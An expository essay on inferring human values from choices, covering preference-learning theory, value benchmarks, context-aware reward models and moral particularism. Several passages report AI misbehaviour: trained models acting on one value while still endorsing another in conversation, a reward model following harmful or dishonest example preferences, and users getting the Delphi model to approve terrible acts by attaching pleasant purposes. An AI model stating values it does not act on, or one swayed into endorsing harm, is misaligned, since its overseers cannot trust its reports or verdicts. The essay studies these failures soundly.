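Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that this doesn't solve the problem. Given a description of her behaviour, a few extra lines of code produce any of the absurd explanations. A sensible explanation also has to include her biases and the size of their effects in each case. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, can change what she will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

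Their claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture supported by argument, but they also proved a result that doesn't depend on it. If you take any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour and reverse both parts, so that she wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what she wants, her behaviour is unchanged and the program is hardly any longer. So simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact reverse, at least in any programming language where such basic operations are short.

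People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what people want and how they make mistakes. They hope a few modest assumptions would let a program infer the rest from data. Assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by chance would already rule out the reversed explanation. It would also help with the prestigious beer example to assume that people who say they regret a purchase usually mean it.

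The Bradley–Terry model already makes one such assumption, that mistakes are random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because many human errors are systematic. They mention a promising alternative that first assumes people are nearly rational, then adjusts the planner to fit their actual errors. Their result therefore doesn't rule out learning what people want, but somebody has to choose the assumptions, and the choice may vary between cultures. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

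### A value and a surface feature that always go together

The Deep Value Benchmark, the test by Ashkinaze and colleagues that pairs values with surface traits, also bears on what lies behind a choice. Nine language models picked the option with the user's apparent value only 30% of the time, but what they got wrong is not obvious.

Ashkinaze and colleagues invented choices between AI assistants in eight fields, such as healthcare and law. They built the choices from 11 values, including avoiding harm, justice and tradition, and 20 pairs of surface traits that people had judged to be shallow. In one example, a user keeps choosing legal assistants that avoid harm and send frequent updates over ones that correct past errors and send few. The test question is a choice between an assistant that avoids harm but sends few updates and one that corrects errors and sends many. Each model had to predict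 the user's choice in 12,000 such questions.

The rate at which the nine models followed the value ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models followed it slightly less often than smaller ones. The rate also varied by value. It was 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism, and lowest for fidelity and self-improvement.

The researchers repeated about 1,300 of the questions with two other prompts. When they told the models to follow the user's underlying values if these conflicted with shallow preferences, the rate rose to 33%. When they asked the models to reason step by step, it fell to 25%, apparently because the written reasoning often mentioned the surface traits.

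### Do the examples favour either reading?

A little algebra shows why the user's past choices support both readings equally. Suppose that a simple model gives each assistant a score of

v × (has the value) + s × (has the trait)

In every past choice, the preferred assistant has both the value and the trait, so its lead is v + s. These choices can show that v + s is large, but they contain no information about v − s, which the test question depends on. A model that split the credit equally between the value and the trait would have v − s = 0 and would have to guess.

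Accordingly, the number of examples made almost no difference. The models followed the value 31% of the time after the fewest examples and 30% after 20 or 40. The benchmark therefore measures what the models assumed before they saw any of the user's choices. It may also exaggerate how strongly they assumed it, because a model that always gave its best guess would choose the trait every time, even if it thought the trait was only slightly more likely to be the reason.

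Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the option with the value isn't always reasonable, and that real values and surface traits are seldom perfectly correlated. These caveats do less to excuse the result with explicit instructions. Those instructions specified which reading to use, and the models still did worse than chance. When the researchers instead told the models which value a user preferred, the models picked the matching option 95% of the time. So the models could identify a value in an option but had trouble inferring the value behind a series of choices.

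We don't know whether human judges would do better. In one check, 20 people learned which value a user preferred and picked the matching option in 91% of trials. In another, 21 people matched descriptions of values and traits to the right options in 98% of trials. Both checks show that the materials were clear, but nobody gave people the past choices and asked them the ambiguous question, so we can't tell whether 30% is unusually low. A person who saw a user choose frequent updates 40 times in a row might also expect her to choose them again.

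### What experiments from 2026 add

All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and there seem to be no published results on this benchmark for newer ones. Experiments from 2026 have instead examined what determines which of two readings a model adopts when the examples fit both.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a small language model on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to valuing affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American political positions. Since the conversations were identical, the earlier documents must have determined which value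 each copy learned.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how long such an effect lasts. Their models chose a ship for each trading run. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of egalitarian rules, and others about dispatchers who maximized profit. The researchers then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same ship. When the motives later led to different ships, the models followed the motive from their documents about 90% of the time.

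The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the two motives conflicted and the correct answer went against the documents. The models that had read about the charter then followed it only 13% of the time, and those that had read about profit followed profit 46% of the time. Baines and colleagues see this as a weakness of teaching values through documents. It's also roughly what a sensible learner should do. For the charter models, profit explains all 8,192 examples with the conflicting cases included, while the charter explains only 98% of them.

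This suggests that a few cases that separate two explanations are more useful for learning human values than thousands that fit both. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) supports this with results from simulated robot tasks. Ordinary methods improved only slightly as the number of comparisons grew from 200 to 2,000, because the extra data reinforced their reliance on misleading features.

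The models that had switched from the charter to profit described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Asking a model which values it has learned may therefore not reveal which ones it will act on.

Larger-scale training may also erase what a model learned from documents. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about badly behaved AI. It then behaved worse in situations like those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason.

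A user's conversations may show why she prefers something better than her choices do, because people often mention their reasons. *AI and My Values* (2026) compared the values that a language model inferred from people's casual chats with the same people's answers to a standard survey of 19 values. The rank correlation was about 0.58. When people compared the two profiles without knowing which was which, 75% thought the survey described them better and 25% chose the model's version. The model did worst on values that had never come up in the chats, and several people felt that it had roughly identified their values but misjudged how strongly they held them.

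## Does adding context as an input close the gap?

If hidden context makes a model of choices go wrong, the obvious remedy is to record the context and give it to the model. In the two-beer example, adding a column for whether the drinker had guests took the model from barely better than a coin toss to nearly perfect. Real contexts are harder to record and to learn from. Researchers have tried letting the context change how much each feature counts, inferring from a few choices what kind of person is choosing, and asking the person.

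### Letting context change how much a feature matters

A robot carrying things around a kitchen can pass over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) point out in *Context Matters* that the owner cares about safety more than speed in both cases. The heat only changes how much the robot's distance from the stove matters for safety. A method that treats the hot stove as a new task has to relearn her priorities.

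Their model therefore has two layers:

calibrated feature = g(feature, state of the kitchen)

reward = w₁ × calibrated feature 1 + w₂ × calibrated feature 2 + …

The weights w represent her priorities, and g represents the effect of context. The value of g should depend strongly on distance when the stove is hot and not at all when it is cold. The program receives 23 numbers describing the scene and has to learn which of them should alter each feature, without being told that heat is the relevant context.

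To learn g, the program asks about one feature at a time. The owner sees two scenes and says which one shows the robot keeping a more appropriate distance from the stove, or says there is no difference. Her answers contain no information about how much she values speed, so the program can reuse the same g when her priorities change.

In tests with simulated users, this method needed about a tenth as many preference comparisons as rival methods to reach the same accuracy. With 5 to 10 comparisons, it was up to 15% more accurate. These counts leave out the 100 to 300 questions that every method had already used to learn its features. The simulated users also suited the method, because they chose according to weighted sums of calibrated features, the same structure the method assumes. The advantage shrank when context affected all three features in a task instead of one.

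Twelve real people then taught the program how far a robot holding a sharp utensil should stay from a person and from a stove. Each answered 100 questions per feature and rated versions trained on 25, 50 or all 100 answers. They rated all of these above a version that ignored context, and the ratings levelled off after about 50 answers. People can evidently answer such questions, but the study didn't compare the method with competing methods.

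The participants also disagreed about how context should matter. Six of the 12 had much the same preference about distance from a person, while the other six had five different variants. For the stove, seven agreed and five each had their own variant. A robot therefore can't learn g from one owner and assume it holds for another.

Even in the stove example, the program sometimes failed in simulated tests to learn that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off, because randomly chosen questions can miss important cases.

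### What online communities reward

Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, used a similar idea to predict which of two Reddit comments would get more net votes. The context was the community where the comments appeared, and the features were 19 qualities of the text. Nine were communication norms, such as politeness and sarcasm, and ten were values, such as tradition and achievement.

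A large language model rewrote comments to have more or less of one of these qualities, with everything else meant to stay the same. Smaller models learned from these rewrites to measure each quality. The preference model then learned how much weight to give each quality in each of 45 communities. Length mattered most in a community where historians answer questions, and sarcasm in one for stories about following instructions exactly in order to cause trouble.

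| Information given to the model | Accuracy on comments from the training period | Accuracy on later comments |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| Text and timing | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| Text, timing and the 19 qualities | 84.9% | 69.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. The norms and values added only 1.2 points, less than half of what timing added. Timing may matter because more people see early comments, and being early has little to do with quality. Li and colleagues also report a 46.6% improvement over GPT-4o, but they had not trained GPT-4o on the communities' votes.

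Norms could still be important despite the small gain. With up to 100,000 pairs of comments per community, a model can learn what members like from the text, without having the qualities listed separately. This is probably also why adding a beer's style to its chemistry made no difference.

The drop in the last column is more worrying. Models trained on comments from 2022 were 15 to 25 points less accurate on comments from January 2023. The experiment can't show whether the communities' tastes changed or new topics came up, but weighting norms and values didn't prevent the drop.

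The weights are also easy to misread. Among the historians, the correlation between a comment's length and its success was only 0.12. A high weight means that a quality helps the model predict votes, but members may not value that quality for its own sake. The experiment with false votes on news comments showed that early votes can also influence later ones.

### Weights for values that depend on the occasion

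In principle, the same approach could describe how a person's values apply in different situations. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose scoring each option by

score in context c = sum over values of (weight of the value in c) × (how well the option serves the value)

Suppose a train scores 9 for ecology and 4 for speed, while a car scores 3 and 8. On holiday, a traveller gives ecology a weight of 0.7 and speed 0.3, so the train scores 7.5 and the car 4.5. On a business trip, her weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the train scores 5 and the car 7. She chooses differently although neither the vehicles nor her idea of ecology has changed.

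The proposal assumes that a society agrees on what each value means, so only the weights vary between people and contexts. It also warns that a very flexible model might give someone different values at 9:00 and 9:01, and suggests limiting the number of contexts that can change the weights.

The 2025 proposal did not include an experiment, and related studies have left context out of their inputs. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) grouped travellers by the values behind their choice of route, but used context features only afterwards, to interpret the groups. Each traveller's context features were also the same for all her choices, so the data couldn't show her weights changing from one trip to the next.

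In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) learned the value weights of groups of simulated firefighters and drivers, and named context-dependent values as future work. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also names them as future work, and adds the question of whether a program could identify the boundaries between contexts on its own.

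### Guessing the kind of person from a few choices

When nobody has recorded the context, a model can try to infer it. Shen and colleagues, who proved that a single Bradley–Terry model has a minimum error when groups differ, also built a system to avoid that error. It trains several reward models at once, along with a "router" that decides how much each one counts for a given question:

chance of choosing A = sum over groups of (weight of the group) × (that group's chance of choosing A)

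The system first finds the groups from ordinary comparisons, without labels showing who belongs to which. The router then learns from just 50 examples with a recorded context for each criterion that users might care about.

On a test with nine criteria, including humour and factual accuracy, the system was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for a single reward model. On a second dataset, with five criteria, the gain was smaller, from 76.3% to 78.3%. The researchers had removed training examples on which all the criteria agreed, which made the data especially hard for a single model. When they trained on a large general dataset instead, the single model scored 80.0% on the nine-criteria test and the system scored 81.1%.

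The "context" in these tests was also unusually informative, because it stated which criterion the user cared about. Recommending an answer is much easier when the user has asked for humour than when you know only that she is at home with three friends. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people often leave their intentions unstated.

The method assumes that the population consists of a number of groups that researchers choose in advance, and that each user's preferences are a blend of the groups' preferences. If everyone in the training data likes a wristband more when other people wear it, no blend will match the preferences of the students who took theirs off when the "geeks" next door began wearing them.

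*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) presents a network that reads some of a new person's choices and predicts the next one, without retraining or fixed groups. The method assumes that everyone judges options by a weighted sum of the same known features, and that only the weights differ between people.

They prove that a simple network of this kind can mispredict a new person's choices even when given unlimited examples of that person's past choices. They conclude that choices alone are not enough, but the proof covers only networks that apply one fixed linear rule to a summary of the choices. If their assumptions about people are right, ordinary logistic regression on enough of the person's choices would find that person's weights.

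Their remedy, recording how long each choice takes, is useful anyway because it shows how strongly people prefer one option. In a standard theory of decisions, people gather evidence until they reach a threshold, so they choose faster when the options differ more in value. If d is the difference in value, and a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, the theory implies that

average choice / average time = 2d

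When d rises from 4 to 8, the share of choices in which a person picks the better option rises only from 98.2% to 99.97%, so the choices look almost the same, but the average time to choose halves.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 42 people who chose between pairs of snacks, knowing they would get one item from the chosen pair at random. Given 16 choices, the network predicted the choices of people unlike those in its training data with 63.1% accuracy. Adding response times raised the accuracy to 70.5%. The network's features came from each person's earlier ratings of the foods, so it only had to learn how that person combined those ratings.

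Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a reward model that takes up to 64 example comparisons as input when scoring a new pair of answers. The method assumes that all the examples reflect one criterion. On a benchmark of answer quality, the model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model without examples scored 70.2%, so even with 64 examples the new model did only slightly better on this test.

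They also reversed the preferences in some of the examples and counted how often the model reversed its judgments on moral dilemmas. With 64 examples, the share of reversed judgments differed from the share of reversed examples by about 8 percentage points on average. The model therefore follows a mixture of preferences quite closely, which is a problem if the mixture comes from a hidden context. If it were given a drinker's choices from evenings alone and evenings with guests, without labels for which were which, it would probably learn a blend that suits neither situation.

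When Hong and colleagues supplied examples that favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed this preference up to 89% of the time. A model can infer from a few examples which criterion someone is using, but it can't infer from them whether that criterion is good.

### Asking people what they like

An interview can supply information that would take many choices to infer, such as why a photograph of an old street appeals to someone. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026), 30 people in their twenties rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5. A language model then asked each of them 35 questions in Japanese about the subjects, stories and everyday scenes they liked and their reactions to images.

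A neural network learned to predict each person's ratings from the images alone. A language model then looked at photographs whose ratings simpler trial models had predicted poorly, read notes from the interview, and suggested new features to explain the errors. Another language model scored every photograph on these features, and gradient boosting combined the scores with the network's prediction.

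On 45 photographs held back for testing, the average error fell from 0.561 points to 0.549. This improvement was statistically significant but only about a hundredth of a point. Most of it didn't depend on the interview, since the same system without the interview notes had an error of 0.552. With another way of combining the features, the error was 0.553 with or without the notes.

Abe and colleagues conclude that the interview was crucial, because the improvement over the image-only network was no longer significant without it. But the relevant difference, between 0.552 and 0.549, is tiny. The interview may have helped more with the photographs people loved. For those rated 5, the full system's error was on average 21% smaller than the image-only network's, although there were only 59 such ratings.

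Human participants who had seen 255 of another person's ratings and a summary of that person's interview made larger errors than any of the AI systems, and their errors were biased towards their own tastes.

### Can a model know someone's taste better than she does?

At least two weeks later, the participants rated the 45 test photographs again, and their ratings changed on average by more than the system's error. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person can later.

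The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a second rating contains fresh noise and a model's prediction need not. In the earlier example, 30 units of a single rating's variance came from shared taste, 30 from private taste and 40 from noise. When someone rates the same things twice, both kinds of taste cancel out but the noise in both ratings remains, so the average squared difference is 40 + 40, or 80. A model that captures shared taste perfectly but has no information about the person's private taste has an average squared error of 30 + 40, or 70, which is lower than the error from using the person's own second ratings.

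The image-only network also beat the second ratings, so the interview can't explain the result. The models had the further advantage of learning from ratings that each person gave in the same part of the experiment as the test ratings. If someone was in a generous mood that day, the training data reflected it, whereas their second ratings came from a different day.

The result does show that ratings of photographs are unstable, so a model's remaining error doesn't necessarily mean it has missed something lasting about the person. Nobody recorded why the ratings changed. If mood or surroundings caused some of the changes, recording those conditions might have made the second ratings more predictable, but if the changes were random, interviews couldn't have helped predict them.

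### What recording more context can't easily fix

The number of possible contexts doubles with each yes-or-no fact about an occasion, so twenty facts give more than a million combinations, most of which will never appear in the training data. A model can avoid this problem by assuming that each fact has a separate effect, which takes only 20 extra numbers, or 210 if every pair of facts can also interact. But a prestigious beer may impress people only if there are guests, they know about beer, and they can see the label, which is an interaction among three facts.

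Some of the most useful facts are private. Predicting what someone will serve her guests may require recording who they are and what they think of her, which they may not have agreed to. Abe and colleagues note that a trained model of someone's taste could itself identify her, and suggest keeping it on a system she controls. Li and colleagues warn that better models of what communities value could help advertisers and political campaigns manipulate people.

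Asking people also fails when they don't know what influenced them. The people who drank the same cola mixture under different brands believed that the drinks differed. If an interviewer had asked them about flavour, they would have answered sincerely but left out the only thing that differed, the picture of the brand. People may also want to impress the interviewer, as the Music Lab participants who claimed to know an invented band probably did.

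### Which context effects could these methods reach?

None of the experiments in this section gave people the same object with different labels, prices or audiences and then tested whether a model could predict the difference in their judgments. The table shows what each approach would need to predict that difference.

| Approach | Expectation | Culture | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context changes the weights | A record of the label or price; untested | A record of the group; tested on online communities but not on countries | A record of who is watching; untested |
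| Infer the person or group from choices | Examples made under the same label; untested | Similar people in the training data, or shared features; untested across countries | Examples made in front of the same audience; untested |
| Interview the person | Awareness of the label's effect; untested | Questions about background; tested only on one group of young people, in Japanese | Honest answers about wanting to impress; untested |

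Culture is the easiest of the three to capture because a person's upbringing stays the same from one choice to the next and affects many of them. A model may be able to infer it from twenty of her ratings, even if nobody asks where she grew up. A price tag can change between two sips, so the model can't learn its effect from her earlier ratings unless it also knows which price she saw each time.

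Researchers could test this directly for expectation by training a model on the existing Bonn wine ratings made at €3 and €18, with the price as an input, and testing it on those made at €6. Even a perfect result would not close most of the gap, because the stated price explained so little of the variation between sips. Culture likewise explained only a small part of how people ranked the ten smells.

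The Indonesian bank's experiment with platinum and plain cards could provide a similar test for signalling. A model given the card's appearance and some facts about each customer might predict quite well who would accept. But if the bank used the model to offer platinum cards to many more people, the card would become less exclusive, and the predictions might stop being accurate.

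## Can every context effect be written as a feature?

A dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the fruit bowl, but would have taken one if there had been two. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) used cases like this to argue that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without also knowing the person's aims, values or norms.

A model that gives every option a fixed score can't fit the guest's choices, because "nothing" has to score higher than "apple" when there is one apple and lower when there are two. The obvious fix is to add a column for whether the apple is the last one. Such columns may take a lot of work to fill in. Two further questions are whether a suitable column always exists and whether a program could learn how to use it.

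### Is the last apple a different option?

With the extra column, taking the last apple and taking an apple when another remains become two options. If the guest scores the first 1, the second 5, and taking nothing 3, these scores fit all her choices.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, fit the same choices without treating the apple as two different options. They add a list of the options that a norm forbids on each menu, and the guest picks the best option that the norm allows. On this account, she wants the apple both times, but good manners rule it out on the first menu.

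The two accounts predict the same behaviour but explain it differently. In the first, she would rather go without than take the last apple, while in the second, she would rather have it but obeys a rule. We can't tell from her choices which account is right, just as we can't tell from a drinker's purchases whether she enjoys serving prestigious beer or gives in to pressure.

In another of Sen's examples, which Bossert and Suzumura also discuss, the added option gives the chooser information. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine reveals something about the house, so "tea" becomes "tea at a house where people take cocaine". A high price on a wine list similarly affects expectations. The second apple changes what taking the first one means to the other guests, without revealing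 anything about the first apple itself.

### What if any redescription is allowed?

The philosopher John Broome objected in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that if we may split an option into several whenever choices look inconsistent, no choices will ever count as inconsistent. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) examines this objection in detail.

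Broome's example is a man called Maurice. Given a choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays at home. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences seem to go round in a circle. Maurice replies that there are two ways of staying at home. Turning down a mountaineering trip makes him look like a coward, and turning down Rome does not. His ranking is then:

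home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

The preferences are no longer circular. But anyone with circular preferences could remove the circle in the same way, with or without a good reason, so the rule against circular preferences would no longer exclude anything.

Lists of forbidden choices have the same weakness. For each menu, we could forbid everything except what the person took, and any behaviour would fit. Bossert and Suzumura instead test a person's choices against a norm that somebody has already specified, so their method still needs the outside information that Sen asked for.

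Broome responds by treating two outcomes as different only if the difference could justify preferring one to the other. Good manners can justify leaving the last apple, so being the last one counts as a difference. If the wish not to look like a coward can't justify a preference, then staying at home is a single outcome for Maurice, and his preferences are irrational. Broome also considers a variant that allows any distinction but requires people to be indifferent between two outcomes when the difference between them doesn't justify a preference.

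Both versions require someone to judge which differences could justify a preference before the options can be described, so the description already contains a judgment about what matters. Dreier, another philosopher, wanted to leave more of this judgment to Maurice. He suggested asking Maurice whether he cares about the relation between the options, for instance whether he would rank "home instead of Rome" above mountaineering. Mamou objects that someone could make the same three choices for a different reason, such as feeling homesick in Rome only when she knows she could have stayed at home. She might fail Dreier's test and still have preferences that make sense.

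Statisticians reject pointless distinctions by testing them on new choices. A feature for "last one" is worth keeping if it also predicts that the guest will leave the last biscuit, whereas one for "8:14 on Tuesday" can explain a single choice perfectly but won't help predict any other.

This test doesn't always agree with Broome's. Irrelevant numbers can sway what people will pay, so including them as a feature would improve the predictions, but few people would say such numbers justify paying more. A program can therefore learn from data which differences affect choices, but it needs something besides that data to learn which differences justify a preference.

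### Dependence without a short rule

Suppose a record contains every descriptive fact about a situation, including the price, the company and the number of apples left. Most philosophers accept that two situations with identical records can't differ in value. If one act is cruel and another isn't, some descriptive fact about them must also differ. Philosophers call this supervenience. Väyrynen summarises it in *Shapelessness in Context* as the idea that there is no evaluative difference without a non-evaluative one.

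If supervenience is true, some recordable difference accompanies every context effect on the value of something, so every such effect can in principle be written as a feature. But the claim that a finite rule connects the facts to the verdicts is much stronger than the claim that the verdicts depend on the facts.

If only twenty yes-or-no facts matter, a table with one row for each combination could list the correct verdict on every possible case. Supervenience guarantees that each row has only one verdict, but it doesn't guarantee that any rule shorter than the table gives the same verdicts. If there is no end to the facts that could matter, the table is infinite.

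A program that relies on supervenience alone can't learn anything about new cases. Suppose it has seen 1,000 rows and has to predict another. Of all the possible tables that agree with those 1,000 rows, half have "wrong" in the new row and half "not wrong". The examples are useful only if the program also assumes some pattern, such as that similar cases usually have the same verdict.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, philosophers have often used supervenience to argue that there must be true, absolute moral principles. This argument may establish little, because each "principle" could cover a single row of the table.

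### Graceful, kind and cruel

In 1959 the philosopher Frank Sibley argued that no list of ordinary features is enough to establish that something is graceful. He separated features that anyone with normal sight and hearing can notice, such as a curved line, from qualities that take taste or sensitivity to perceive, such as being balanced, delicate or dynamic. A vase is graceful because of its ordinary features, but different things are graceful because of different ones. "Square" can be defined by sides and angles, whereas no description of a vase in ordinary terms, however full, logically guarantees that it is graceful, even if it rules out everything that usually spoils gracefulness. Sibley did allow that ordinary features can show that an aesthetic word doesn't apply, as when a painting can't be garish because it is entirely pale grey.

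Sibley's argument concerns logical guarantees, so it allows for good predictions. "Dynamic" is on his list of aesthetic terms, and Iigaya and colleagues could predict fairly well from a painting's pixels whether people would call it dynamic. Those people had already used the sensitivity Sibley describes when they rated the paintings. The model learned which pixels went with their ratings, and it could be right most of the time without any set of pixels guaranteeing the answer.

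The philosopher Jonathan Dancy similarly argues that, in morals, any consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* describes an example in which telling the truth is generally good, but willingly telling it to a Gestapo agent is not, even if the agent only asks the time of day.

A reason that changes direction doesn't rule out a simple rule. Let T be 1 if someone tells the truth and 0 otherwise, and let G be 1 if the listener is a Gestapo agent. Then the formula

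value = T − 2 × T × G

adds a point for telling the truth to most people and subtracts one for telling it to the agent. This is the same device that lets a hot stove change how much distance matters to a kitchen robot.

The harder problem is that exceptions have their own exceptions. Väyrynen quotes an example from the philosopher Simon Kirchin about a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it with her may be cruel, but it may be kind if the chocolate would rot her teeth. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, sharing may be kinder after all. Each of these reversals needs another term in the formula. A finite formula of this sort can cover them all if the list of reversals ends, but not otherwise.

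Dancy is a moral particularist, meaning he is sceptical about the role of principles in morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the most defensible version of particularism is that there may be some moral principles, but good moral judgment doesn't depend on them. A particularist of this kind could accept that a formula exists and still think a wise person doesn't need it.

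John McDowell, another philosopher, questioned whether evaluative words follow any pattern that we could describe without using them. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not being cruel. McDowell argued that we could list a great many cruel acts in neutral terms and still be unable to say in those terms what they have in common. We might have to understand cruelty first to see the pattern. Philosophers now call this idea "shapelessness".

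McDowell claimed only that there may be no such pattern. Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature that there isn't one, and doubts that the problem has much to do with values. "Painful" is also hard to define without using the idea of pain, and philosophers have trouble defining even "horse" and "red". Image-recognition software can identify horses without a definition, so the lack of a definition doesn't prevent a program from learning a word from examples.

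### If we can learn a word, must there be a pattern?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, give an example with several reversals. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she did it to save a life, and change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first verdict. Descriptive information changes the verdict each time, and they argue that it must do so according to some pattern. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their argument, which goes roughly as follows:

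1. Someone who understands a word like "wrong" can apply it correctly to cases she hasn't met before.
2. She learned it from a finite number of examples.
3. The best explanation is that the examples have something in common, which she picked up and now recognises in new cases.
4. What they have in common may be complicated, and may take the form "this or that or the other", but it has to be there. Otherwise people would be applying one word consistently to a random assortment of acts.

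Particularists reject the third step, and Tsu collects several of their replies. Garfield argues that a pattern would have to be short and clear for people to learn it, yet nobody has managed to state one even for "game". This is not a strong objection, because people follow many patterns that they can't state, including the grammar of their own language. Tsu answers that we would then need an account of how people pick up a pattern they can't put into words. Machine learning now provides at least an illustration of how this can happen, since networks regularly learn from examples to make distinctions that their programmers couldn't write down.

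Two other replies come from research on how people use concepts. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people recognised robins as birds faster than penguins, which suggests that they compare things with typical examples instead of looking for a property that all birds share. Horty suggests that people learn rules of thumb with exceptions. For example, if we hear that Tweety is a bird, we assume it flies, but we drop that assumption if we then hear that Tweety is a penguin.

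Tsu is right that neither account requires all birds, or all wrong acts, to have a property in common. But both describe patterns that a program could use. "Call it a bird if it is more like a robin than like a bat" is a rule, and so is "assume that birds fly, except for penguins and ostriches". These replies count against a neat definition of wrongness, but they give no reason to think a program couldn't learn to recognise wrong acts from their features.

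The reply based on McDowell's work is a bigger problem for a model that has only object features. On this view, the unity may come from the people who use the word, because their shared interests, feelings and sense of what matters lead them to group the same acts together. Tsu gives the example of an elderly Chinese man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. Chinese people may recognise this as an act of filial piety, while a foreigner could watch it several times and have no idea why it counts as one.

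If this is right, a program could not learn the concept from a complete description of the dance alone. It would also need information about how people in that community see such acts. That information is still descriptive, so supervenience still holds, but it describes the judges as well as the act. In the terms used for beer and paintings, f(object) would not capture the concept, but f(object, context, person) might.

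The argument from learning therefore gives good reason to expect some pattern, at least in cases where people agree. It doesn't show that the pattern can be stated in a sentence, or that it lies in the acts alone. It gives less reason to expect a pattern in hard cases, where people who have learned the same word apply it differently.

### What can a trained network show?

Dancy suggested that neural networks might explain how people can classify moral situations without principles. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, tested this idea by training small networks to classify moral cases, and came to doubt it. He asks whether we can describe the similarities between cases with "surveyable" standards, meaning standards short and simple enough for a person to take in. Such a standard may count for or against an act without settling whether the act is right, as "it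 caused suffering" does.

There is also a more general reason why networks can't support the claim that morality has no pattern. A trained network is a finite list of numbers with instructions for adding and multiplying them, so it is a finite rule. If it classifies new cases well, those cases must have had some regularity for it to learn. But a successful network is good support for the more cautious kind of particularism, because it classifies cases without any principle that a person could read.

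Delphi was a much larger attempt. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released this language model in 2021 and described it in a journal article in 2025. It was trained on about 1.7 million examples of people's judgments on everyday situations, and its verdicts could change when users added circumstances. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. It also classified exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong, so it hadn't simply learned that saving a child excuses everything.

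These are the kinds of reversal Dancy describes, and nobody wrote a rule for each one. But users soon got Delphi to approve of terrible acts by adding a pleasant-sounding purpose, such as making everyone happy. Delphi had apparently learned that a good purpose often excuses an act, but hadn't learned well enough when it doesn't. A high score on ordinary cases can hide this kind of mistake, because people rarely write down their judgments of cases like genocide that makes everyone happy.

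A model's success and failure are both hard to interpret. If it handles a thousand exceptions correctly, a particularist can say it will get the next one wrong. If it fails, a generalist, who thinks moral judgment depends on principles, can say it needed more examples. Models can still show how well a given set of inputs predicts people's judgments, which matters more for practical purposes than whether the exceptions ever end.

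### Learning with a human sense of similarity

Tsu also objects that Jackson, Pettit and Smith expect people to apply the same moral word to similar acts, but don't explain what makes two acts similar. Any two acts are alike in some respects and different in others. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested how much the measure of similarity a program is given affects how well it learns.

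People in the United States read short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and no longer bringing wine to a friend's house because the friend is a recovering alcoholic. They rated each action from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities, including fairness and compassion. Other people rated how similar the actions were, two at a time.

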